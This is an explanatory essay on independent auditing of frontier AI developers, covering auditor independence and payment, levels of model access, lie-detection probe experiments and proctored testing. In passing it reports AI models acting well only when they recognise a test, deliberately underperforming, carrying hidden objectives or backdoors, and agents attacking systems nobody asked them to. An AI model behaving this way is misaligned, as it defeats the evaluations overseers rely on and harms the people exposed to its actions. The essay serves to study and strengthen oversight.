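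The narrower version is easier to do now. It also directs effort sensibly, for example by suggesting that outsiders repeat tests in which a model scored just below a danger threshold. But outsiders can do little to reassure someone who distrusts the developer if the developer decides when they may look and what they may see.

### Objections to the proposal

Auditing could turn into box-ticking. Once a test score becomes a requirement, companies have an incentive to raise the score whether or not the product gets safer, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want standards with lasting goals but methods that can change as AI does. Auditors would choose their own tests, and a new oversight body would inspect the auditors. If auditors have too much freedom, though, companies could shop around for a lenient one. METR's first review suggests that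 checklists are still worth having, but that someone needs to question the answers, since Anthropic's initial answer about training pressure would have satisfied a checklist.

Audits could also give people false confidence. In finance, the public tends to think that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its assurance level. This should help people who read the report, but not those who see only a press release, where "independently audited" could mean three weeks of testing or years of inspections.

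The published findings may also look better than the auditor's original ones, because companies can fix problems before publication. This is good for safety but can hide how careless a company was at first. After Anthropic revised its sabotage report in March, METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones, and listed them in an appendix. In May it published one review of the report as it stood and another that allowed for expected corrections. METR recommends the first, and other auditors would do well to copy this practice.

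Cost is a weaker objection, since a leading developer could easily afford AAL-1 or AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy for fields such as health and defence, which would give companies a reason to pay. Skilled labour may limit auditing more than money does. METR's first review took about ten weeks and covered one kind of risk at one company.

The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of the most important things. The assurance levels describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked the evidence, but good access doesn't make a bad test valid. If a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, an AAL-2 auditor could rerun the test, get the same score and confirm a meaningless result. Brundage and colleagues do ask auditors to check that tests measure what they are meant to, but how to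 do this is often an unsolved research problem. METR had unusually good access in the autumn of 2026, yet it found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. For now, auditors can more easily confirm who can copy a model's weights, or whether a company followed its own release rules, than confirm that a model is safe.

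## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic chose METR to review its risk reports, and it could choose someone else next time. In most audits, the company being audited likewise chooses the auditor and pays the bill. An auditor whose income comes from a company has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

### How an auditor goes easy on a client

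Suppose a developer says its coding agent rarely deletes files it should leave alone, and hires a firm to check. The firm counts 12 such deletions in 10,000 tasks. It must then decide whether 12 counts as "rarely", whether vague instructions excuse some of the deletions, and whether to test longer tasks, on which the agent might do worse. Honest auditors could disagree about each of these decisions, so the firm can favour its client without writing anything false.

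The developer's choice of firm biases the result before the audit begins. The developer can talk to several firms before signing a contract, and it has an obvious reason to prefer an undemanding one. If developers act on that preference, undemanding firms will do more of the audits, even if everyone involved is honest.

An audit firm paid by the company it audits wants to keep that client. A harsh report may lose the firm next year's fee, while a gentle one does it no harm unless the agent later causes a disaster that people trace back to the audit. This pressure is greater in frontier AI than in accounting, because a big accounting firm has thousands of clients and only a handful of companies build frontier AI.

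The firm may also sell the developer other services, or earn money by installing the developer's products for its own customers. The audit may then be worth much less to the firm than this other business, and colleagues whose bonuses depend on that business won't welcome a bad report.

People also move between the two. An auditor who hopes for a job at the developer has a reason not to annoy the people who would do the hiring. One who used to work there may be checking the work of friends. (Former staff are also useful, since they know where to look for problems.)

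Even an auditor that charges nothing can feel some of this pressure, because it needs access to models and documents, and the developer can offer that access to a friendlier auditor next time. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard that AI evaluators have written for themselves can't deal with this problem.

Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron had almost all of these features. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

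The Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred financial auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it made members of an audit team wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client. It also moved the choice of auditor from the company's managers to a committee of independent directors, although the company still pays the auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when the client no longer chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a randomised experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran there with the state's pollution regulator.

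Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the regulator. Each factory hired its own auditor. The researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them into a new system for two years, while the others carried on as before. The new system made several changes at once:

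- **Random assignment.** A factory got an auditor at random and could not pick or replace it.
- **Central payment.** The auditor received a fixed fee from a common fund, whatever it found. The fee was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- **Re-checks.** Engineers from independent technical institutes revisited a random sample of factories soon after the auditor and measured the same pollutants again.
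- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks.

The researchers also took their own measurements at factories under the old system and found that 59% broke the legal limit for particulates (the fine solids in smoke), which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had reported that only 7% did, and a suspicious number of their readings were just below the limit.

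Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that actually broke the limit. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

Average pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The drop was modest, but it came mainly from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear once the regulator could see their real emissions. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its audits.

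The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the factories in the new system got all of them at once. It is therefore not evidence that central payment alone would have worked. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no re-checks might have invented the numbers without visiting the factory.

### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators, like environmental engineers, have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient firm and remove the firm's hope of renewal. Re-checks could also work, with a second team rerunning a few of the auditor's tests, chosen at random, on the same version of the model. This would cost much less than a second audit, and the first auditor would not know in advance which tests the second team would repeat.

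Other parts of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. The regulator had hundreds of factories and a market of auditors who could do roughly the same job. Few groups can test a frontier model well, and they specialise, so it makes little sense to randomly assign a biosecurity group to a computer security audit. With two or three qualified candidates, a random draw still stops the developer from choosing, but it leaves an unhappy auditor with few alternatives.

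A bigger difference is that a probe in a chimney gives a number, which can be compared with a legal limit. If the auditor reports 140 and the engineers measure 300 a few days later, the auditor has to explain the gap. But two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a transcript shows misaligned behaviour, so a disagreement is weak evidence that either was biased. Paying AI auditors for accuracy would work for questions with a definite answer, such as who had permission to copy a model's weights, but it would work badly for a question like whether the model is safe.

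Gujarat's regulator could also order a factory to shut down, so an honest report had consequences. A factory reveals little when an auditor measures its chimney emissions, but an AI developer has to trust the auditor with secrets worth billions of dollars, so developers will want some say over who audits them. A reasonable compromise would be to let them object to an auditor for stated security reasons and have someone else decide whether the objection is fair.

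Many of the Gujarat auditors apparently invented results. There is no evidence that AI evaluators do this, and they are more likely to make a series of small judgements that favour the client. Better incentives should reduce this bias too, but the improvement would be much harder to measure.

### Who could pay instead

The appendix on payment in Brundage and colleagues' paper covers the risks of having the auditee pay, and the alternatives. The main options differ in whom the auditor has to please:

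| Who pays | Main advantage | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Quick to arrange, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost | The auditor fears losing the client | Accenture at Anthropic |
| All developers, through a levy | No single company controls the auditor's income | Someone has to collect and share out the money, and the industry may gain influence over them | The board that oversees US financial auditors |
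| Government | No commercial ties, and possibly legal power to demand access | Political pressure, and difficulty hiring scarce experts | UK AI Security Institute |
| An insurer | The insurer loses money if the audit misses a costly problem | It cares mainly about harms it would have to pay for | Underwriters Laboratories in its early years |
| Philanthropists | The auditor needs no fees from developers | Donors have views and investments of their own | METR |

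Using a levy to pay for every audit would do little if each developer could still pick its auditor, because lenient firms would still get the work. An independent body would also have to assign the auditors, and companies would probably not all join such a scheme unless the law made them. In principle, this option comes closest to what worked in Gujarat.

Government funding is the easiest to arrange in countries that already have a testing institute. But governments also want their own AI industry to succeed, and a minister can cut the budget of an institute that embarrasses a company the government favors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House prefers the industry to find ways to police itself.

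Insurers have the best motive to get audits right when the risk is an ordinary accident, because an inaccurate audit costs them money. Fire insurers helped set up Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s for this reason. The motive is weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than it has promised to pay, and no policy would cover the worst outcomes people fear from AI. It is still unclear which AI risks ordinary policies cover, and Brundage and colleagues ask governments to quickly settle insurers' questions about exclusions.

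Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent testing so far. It can free an evaluator from relying on fees, but a wealthy donor may also own shares in an AI company. For example, many Anthropic employees care about AI safety and own valuable stock in the company. If they give generously to the groups that evaluate Anthropic, those groups' funding will indirectly depend on Anthropic's share price.

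### Anthropic hires Accenture

Developers began to promise outsiders much closer access in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

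As a first step, Amodei wanted every frontier company to give a team of embedded evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as its employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever its rivals did, and named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Altman made a matching promise for OpenAI on September 12, according to Mowshowitz. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also supported the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

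Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison is good for access but poor for independence. Bank supervisors work for a regulator, so the bank doesn't choose them or decide whether to keep them. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic would choose the evaluators, at least at first.

On September 18, Anthropic named its first choice, a commercial partner called Faculty, which is a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty would test and attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and try out their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic concedes that there is "no settled system for funding independent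 evaluation".

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company also said that the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but that neither source existed yet. Anthropic deserves some credit for saying so. A company that waited for an ideal funding system might go years without evaluators.

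Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fees. Accenture's revenue is around $70 billion a year, so even the whole of Anthropic's billion would equal only about 1.4 percent of one year's revenue. A small nonprofit with one large client would have more to lose. But Stanciuc notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In December 2025, the two companies announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and offer a joint product that helps companies adopt Claude Code. Accenture therefore earns money when businesses adopt Claude, and a report that discouraged them would hurt its sales as well as Anthropic's.

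### The open letter

On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with conditions for embedded evaluation. The Forum is a coalition of evaluation groups that includes METR and AVERI. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs it. More than 100 people signed the letter at first, including Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Transluce's *Governance* page later put the number of signatories above 200.

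AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) covers access and publication as well as independence. On choosing and paying evaluators, it sets these conditions:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies.
- No payment or reward should depend on what the evaluator finds.
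- The evaluator should have funding that it can count on even after an unflattering report, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits.
- Each company should take in several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.

Accenture clearly fails the condition on other business. It may do better on secure funding because five years is a long time in this field, though the investment is expected rather than guaranteed. Nothing public suggests that its pay depends on its findings.

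The letter's organisers also have an interest here, because several of them compete for this work. A ban on other business would exclude most large consulting firms and suit nonprofits such as METR. The ban is still sensible, and it is similar to the one Congress imposed on accountants after Enron.

Anthropic has since moved closer to the letter's condition on using several evaluators. When it took in METR's team in October, it said it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It also said evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate.

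OpenAI's November agreements cover METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The protocol includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The engagements are short. Transluce's lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and a team of six from Apollo will stay for four months. Groups on a short pilot presumably hope for a longer one, which gives OpenAI some leverage over them even if it never mentions it.

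Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo has also worked with OpenAI before, to test the company's methods for training models not to scheme. This experience should help Apollo find problems, but it also means Apollo may be assessing models shaped by methods it has worked on, a situation financial auditors try to avoid.

One proposal to protect trade secrets could make evaluators more dependent on the labs they evaluate. Developers and evaluators have discussed barring reviewers from working at two labs at once, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). If the ban applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would have a single client and could hardly afford to lose it. A ban that applied only to individual staff would protect secrets nearly as well and do less damage to evaluators'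 independence.

### The argument about METR

METR takes no fees from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, so it avoids the commercial conflicts that Accenture has. Its critics worry more about conflicts arising from friendships, careers and shared beliefs. Many people at METR and similar groups have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Many AI company staff come from the same circles.

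Some of the ties are close. METR examined the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. According to Curi, METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Outsiders may still wonder when discussions about the seat began. Curi also notes that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

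*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that industry sceptics see METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic as a reason for Anthropic's rivals to reject it as an evaluator. An evaluator that knows one company well could be too lenient with it or too harsh on the others, and rivals would also worry about exposing their secrets.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes the broadest version of the case. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all of them. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if BP and Shell were the companies and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures". The comparison is fair about appearances, but it leaves out the fact that many of the donors fund this work because they think AI could be catastrophic. Their beliefs might push evaluators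 to exaggerate the danger, while their investments might push evaluators to understate it. Some critics find evaluators too fixated on the end of the world, while *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from within the AI safety community, argues that evaluations have ended up helping the companies.

Bak-Coleman's objections to the evaluators' rules are easier to act on. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, published in December 2025, includes an independence checklist. One question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

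This gap has already mattered in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman's account relies on those disclosures. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it doesn't make the finding more reliable. METR's policy has a good test for such cases, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Many would in this case, and METR could have kept the evaluator from working on the conclusions about Anthropic.

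Conflicts of interest can also make an evaluator too harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar the work. American heart associations are stricter when they write medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing drug maker may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

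AI companies and safety officials reply, correctly, that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former lab staff are well suited to judge what models can do. This is a good argument against banning everyone with a past connection, but it doesn't show that the connections are harmless. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors, which would temporarily shrink the pool of available auditors. Using evaluators with different backgrounds would also help. Accenture has commercial reasons to please Anthropic and METR has social ones, so a conclusion they reached separately would be more credible than one from either alone.

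METR's published record offers some reassurance, since a captured reviewer would probably have avoided criticism as strong as METR's in May. But its reviews have mostly agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, which readers would expect whether the risk was low or METR was a little too trusting. The researchers in Gujarat could tell these two possibilities apart because they went back and measured the smoke.

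## What the auditor is allowed to examine

An AI auditor can examine only what the developer makes available, unlike the engineers in Gujarat, who could measure a factory's smoke with their own instruments. Developers sometimes make very little available. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

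### The kinds of access

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. An auditor could ask for:

- **Outputs.** The auditor sends the model requests and reads its answers. Unlike someone who only reads the system card, the auditor can find out whether the model helps with attacks that the company didn't think to test.
- **Output probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word before it picks one. These numbers help the auditor estimate how close the model came to helping. Twenty refusals in a row look reassuring, but a model with a 2% chance of complying would produce them about two times in three.
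- **Written reasoning.** If an attempted attack fails, the model's chain of thought may reveal whether it was unable to carry out the attack or chose not to. The output may look the same either way.
- **A version without safeguards.** Developers can supply a version that they never trained to refuse, and switch off the filters around it. The auditor can then find out how much help a criminal would get after finding a way past the safeguards.
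- **Activations and weights.** Activations are the numbers a model computes while it works on a request. They may show that the model is deliberately underperforming even if its written reasoning gives no hint of it. With the weights, the auditor can also change the model, for example by training it on a few more examples (fine-tuning) to see whether a hidden skill appears.
- **Training data and methods.** These can show whether the model met the test questions during training, in which case a perfect score would mean little.
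- **Internal documents.** Test logs and records of decisions can show whether the company ran another test, got a worse result and left it out.
- **Staff interviews.** A written policy may require the safety team's approval before a release. Staff can say whether the team had a real chance to object.

Black-box access lets an auditor see only a model's outputs, white-box access gives full access to its internals, and grey-box access is anything in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds the term "outside-the-box" for access to training details, documents and other background information.

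Papers define these levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box. The 2026 paper also counts access to written reasoning and to versions without safeguards as black-box, because the evaluator still sees only text. An audit report should list exactly what the auditor could access, because "black-box" could mean the public chatbot or an unreleased model with its filters off.

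### The argument against black-box audits

In early 2024, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that this could not support a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a language model might receive, so one who finds no failures may just have asked the wrong questions. Some models have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase sets off, and an auditor is unlikely to guess the phrase.

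White-box access lets the auditor calculate how each small change to a request would push the model towards a harmful answer, and follow those calculations (called gradients) to an attack that works. The resulting text often looks like gibberish, so a human tester would probably never think of it. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers first developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models, by using this method on open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is good evidence for white-box methods, but it also means that outsiders can get some of the benefit without the developer's permission.

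White-box access may also give better evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. To test whether a model changes its answers when a user mentions being conservative or liberal, an auditor with black-box access can only compare many conversations, while one with white-box access can check whether the model's activations differ between the two kinds of user. If they don't, the model has no basis for treating those users differently. A capable model's activations probably do differ, though, so this test may rarely rule out this kind of sycophancy.

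Casper and colleagues also worry that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) describes most black-box testing as "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". That description doesn't fit tests that give a model a real task, such as breaking into a practice network, because the tester can see whether the model succeeds.

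Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum an audit needs because it gives direct evidence of how a system behaves in use, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs more. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, interviewed AI researchers and found that the access needed varied greatly with the subject. Casper and colleagues agree that outputs are useful, so none of this contradicts them. Google took a more clearly opposed position in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

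One experiment gives fairly direct support for granting auditors deeper access. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and had teams of auditors look for it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, and the team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

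### What access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure how much access helps an auditor, and whether more data or computing power could make up for a lack of it. (Cen also wrote the 2024 defence of black-box access with Alur.) They simulated audits in which a small neural network, called a probe, acted as the auditor. The probe received the information an auditor would have and learned from labelled examples to give the right answer.

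The researchers varied access, data and compute together. Access ranged from the model's final answer, to the score or probabilities behind it, to the hidden layers through which a neural network processes its input. The probe received the layers nearest the output first. Data was the number of queries or transcripts, and compute was the probe's size in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). They ran each combination 64 times and applied the method to three tasks.

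**Fairness gaps.** The probe had to estimate how much more often a model gave positive answers for one group than for another, such as for men than for women in loan decisions. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 answers for each estimate. Probes had between 500 and 200,000 parameters. With the larger probes, more answers cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Increasing the probe's size cut it by 2 to 10 points, but access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because a fairness gap is measured from the model's answers, so the auditor mainly needs more of them.

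In the experiment on manipulated answers, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a similar input, chosen because it led to the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The researchers trained 1,500 small models for this task and used up to 1,400 queries per model. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

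A probe with only the final answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. The raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference. An auditor restricted to outputs would have missed this kind of cheating. But the simulated developer did not try to forge activations to match the query, and one that did might be much harder to catch.

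The third task, detecting lies, used four real language models with openly available weights: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a separate instruction tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. Training used 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model, and the probe then judged replies about new statements.

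Adding one hidden layer to the probe raised its AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With no hidden layers, the probe reached 0.90 on 3,000 transcripts. With one hidden layer, it reached 0.92 on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger never added more than 0.035 at the largest amount of data.

### An exchange rate between access and data

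Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and developers could treat these results as an exchange rate. If a developer refuses to share a model's hidden layers, how much extra data would make up for it? Take an auditor who has one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. A second auditor has no hidden layers, only the text and a summary of the word probabilities, but can collect more transcripts. With the largest probe, they compare as follows:

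| Model | One hidden layer, 100 transcripts | No hidden layers, more transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.856 (1,000 transcripts) |
| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.932 (3,000 transcripts) |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.915 (3,000 transcripts) |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.884 (3,000 transcripts) |

On Mistral, an auditor without access to the hidden layer needed roughly ten times as many transcripts to do as well as one with access. On Gemma, it took about thirty times as many, and on Llama and Qwen even that was not enough. Mistral's developer could therefore have kept the activations private and offered more queries instead, without leaving the auditor worse off on this task.

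Nobody can work out the rate for a closed model without the access that its developer is refusing. A regulator would have to guess it from open models, and the rates for these four differ.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie they had not trained on. With all the layers and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on familiar lies but 0.67 on new ones. In one new setting, a user announces a harmful purpose and the model deliberately picks the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing in this setting. Llama's did slightly better with word probabilities alone (0.57) than with every layer (0.49). The probes may have learned to recognise a model that someone had told to lie, which is easier than recognising lies in general. Auditors will mostly be looking for lies nobody has labelled, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to what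 they could achieve.

The evidence from simulated audits has other limits. The models in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and had fewer than 1,000 parameters each, so they may be a poor guide to frontier models. The third task used much larger models, but only on benchmark questions. In all three tasks the researchers knew the right answers, but a real auditor does not know them. Better probes might also extract more from the same information.

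The experiments measured only the benefit of reading a model's activations, which is one part of what white-box and outside-the-box access offer. They did not cover gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning, training data or internal documents, and this is their most important limitation for the debate with Casper and colleagues. Still, Goyal and colleagues make a good case that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. For example, a fairness auditor with deep access but only 20 queries would be badly equipped.

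### Access and time for dangerous-capability tests

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators who test AI for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The levels are meant to fill a gap in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves the details open. They describe only what the evaluator gets, unlike the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues.

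| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, versions without safeguards, versions from earlier in training | Standing instructions, sensitive topics in the training data, the safeguards and how well they perform, statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
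| AL2 | AL1 plus word probabilities and fine-tuning | AL1 plus the methods of the company's tests and the settings of the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients and full access to safety filters | AL2 plus full test reports, transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

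The code of practice recommends giving evaluators 20 business days, but they have often had much less. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the recommended time. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a test that went wrong, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. Giving them extra documents also helps little if they have no time to read them.

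Longer tests, like thorough audits, may delay a release or be overtaken by changes to the model.

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier companies could clearly achieve AL2. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, but they relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further. Companies have since promised embedded evaluators much closer access.

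Charnock and colleagues are less optimistic than Goyal and colleagues that more of one resource can make up for less of another. They accept that word probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because the evaluator needs fewer samples. But they expect a backdoor to stay hidden from an evaluator with black-box access, even one who has the full training data. The experiments fit both views. More queries worked well for finding fairness gaps, which show up in the answers, but did not help catch swapped answers when the auditor could see only the outputs.

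For most dangerous-capability tests, AL1 with the full 20 days would already be a large improvement. The evaluator mainly wants to know what the model can do for a determined criminal, and can learn much of this by testing a version without safeguards. Deeper access matters more if the model might be hiding its abilities.

### Trade secrets and security

Deeper access adds to developers' worries about trade secrets and security. Charnock and colleagues warn that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. A version without safeguards would be useful to a criminal. Evaluators who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

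*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the dangers of third-party access into seven types, including theft of the model, accidental leaks, stolen passwords or keys, and accounts that still work after the evaluation ends. The report comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and had Google's support. It rates each danger separately for six kinds of access, which is sensible because an auditor who reads meeting notes needs different precautions from one who works with the model's weights.

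Other industries have dealt with similar problems, and developers could copy several of their methods:

- **On-site reading rooms.** Auditors read documents or examine the model on the company's premises and take no copies away. Companies use similar "clean rooms" when they inspect each other's records before a merger. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. The drawback is that a company may be able to watch what the auditors do on its machines. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent this.
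- **Non-disclosure terms.** A contract makes the auditor liable for leaks, and may limit the most sensitive material to a few named people. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own staff may be the greater risk, because rivals regularly try to hire them. The terms need to be narrow enough that the auditor can still report a problem.
- **Secure remote access.** The auditor sends instructions to the developer's servers, which run the analysis and return the results. This allows many white-box methods without letting anyone copy the weights. The auditor could also develop a test on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one. Remote access isn't completely safe, since someone might reconstruct part of a model from enough results, and in 2024 Casper and colleagues considered the design of such systems an open problem.
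- **Staged release of detail.** The company starts with a summary and shows more where the auditor needs it. For example, it might first state whether its own test results agree with the auditor's, then explain its methods, and finally show the transcripts. OpenAI has given METR a statement of the first kind. This protects secrets well, but the auditor has to trust the early answers and know when to ask for more.

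Setting up these methods takes staff time, and some requests will still be unreasonable. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to challenge a request and have someone else decide.

Brundage and colleagues add that if a company refuses without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning that the refusal counts against the company in the conclusion. Financial auditing has established practice for clients who withhold evidence. If the developer in the hospital example refused to supply a version without safeguards, the auditor should not pass the model just because the public version turned down every request. The report should say that the developer withheld the evidence needed to support its claim.

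## Proctored testing: who runs the test and under what conditions

An auditor with excellent access to a model can still get a misleading score if the developer decides how to run the test. Schools and professional bodies address a similar problem by appointing exam supervisors who gain nothing if the candidate passes.

### What a proctor does

A proctor (in Britain, an invigilator) checks that the right person has turned up, gives everyone the same paper, keeps phones out, watches the clock and collects every script. Examiners then mark the scripts with a scheme they wrote beforehand. Each duty has a counterpart in AI testing:

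| In the exam room | In an AI test | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Check who is sitting the exam | Fix the model version | The company tests one model and releases another |
| Give everyone the same paper | Fix the questions and prompts | The developer tries many wordings and keeps the best |
| Say which books and calculators candidates may use | Fix the tools, interface and safeguards | One model can search the web and its rival can't |
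| Allow one sitting | Fix the number of attempts | A lucky attempt hides the failures |
| Stop everyone at the same time | Fix the computing budget | One model gets far longer to think |
| Write the marking scheme first | Fix the scoring rule | Borderline answers all count as correct |
| Collect every script | Report every run | Bad runs disappear |

A proctor who runs the test has more control than one who only watches. Someone watching a developer's staff can see whether they follow the rules today, but not whether they ran the same test 20 times last week and picked the best model. The proctor therefore needs either questions the developer has never seen or a complete record of earlier runs.

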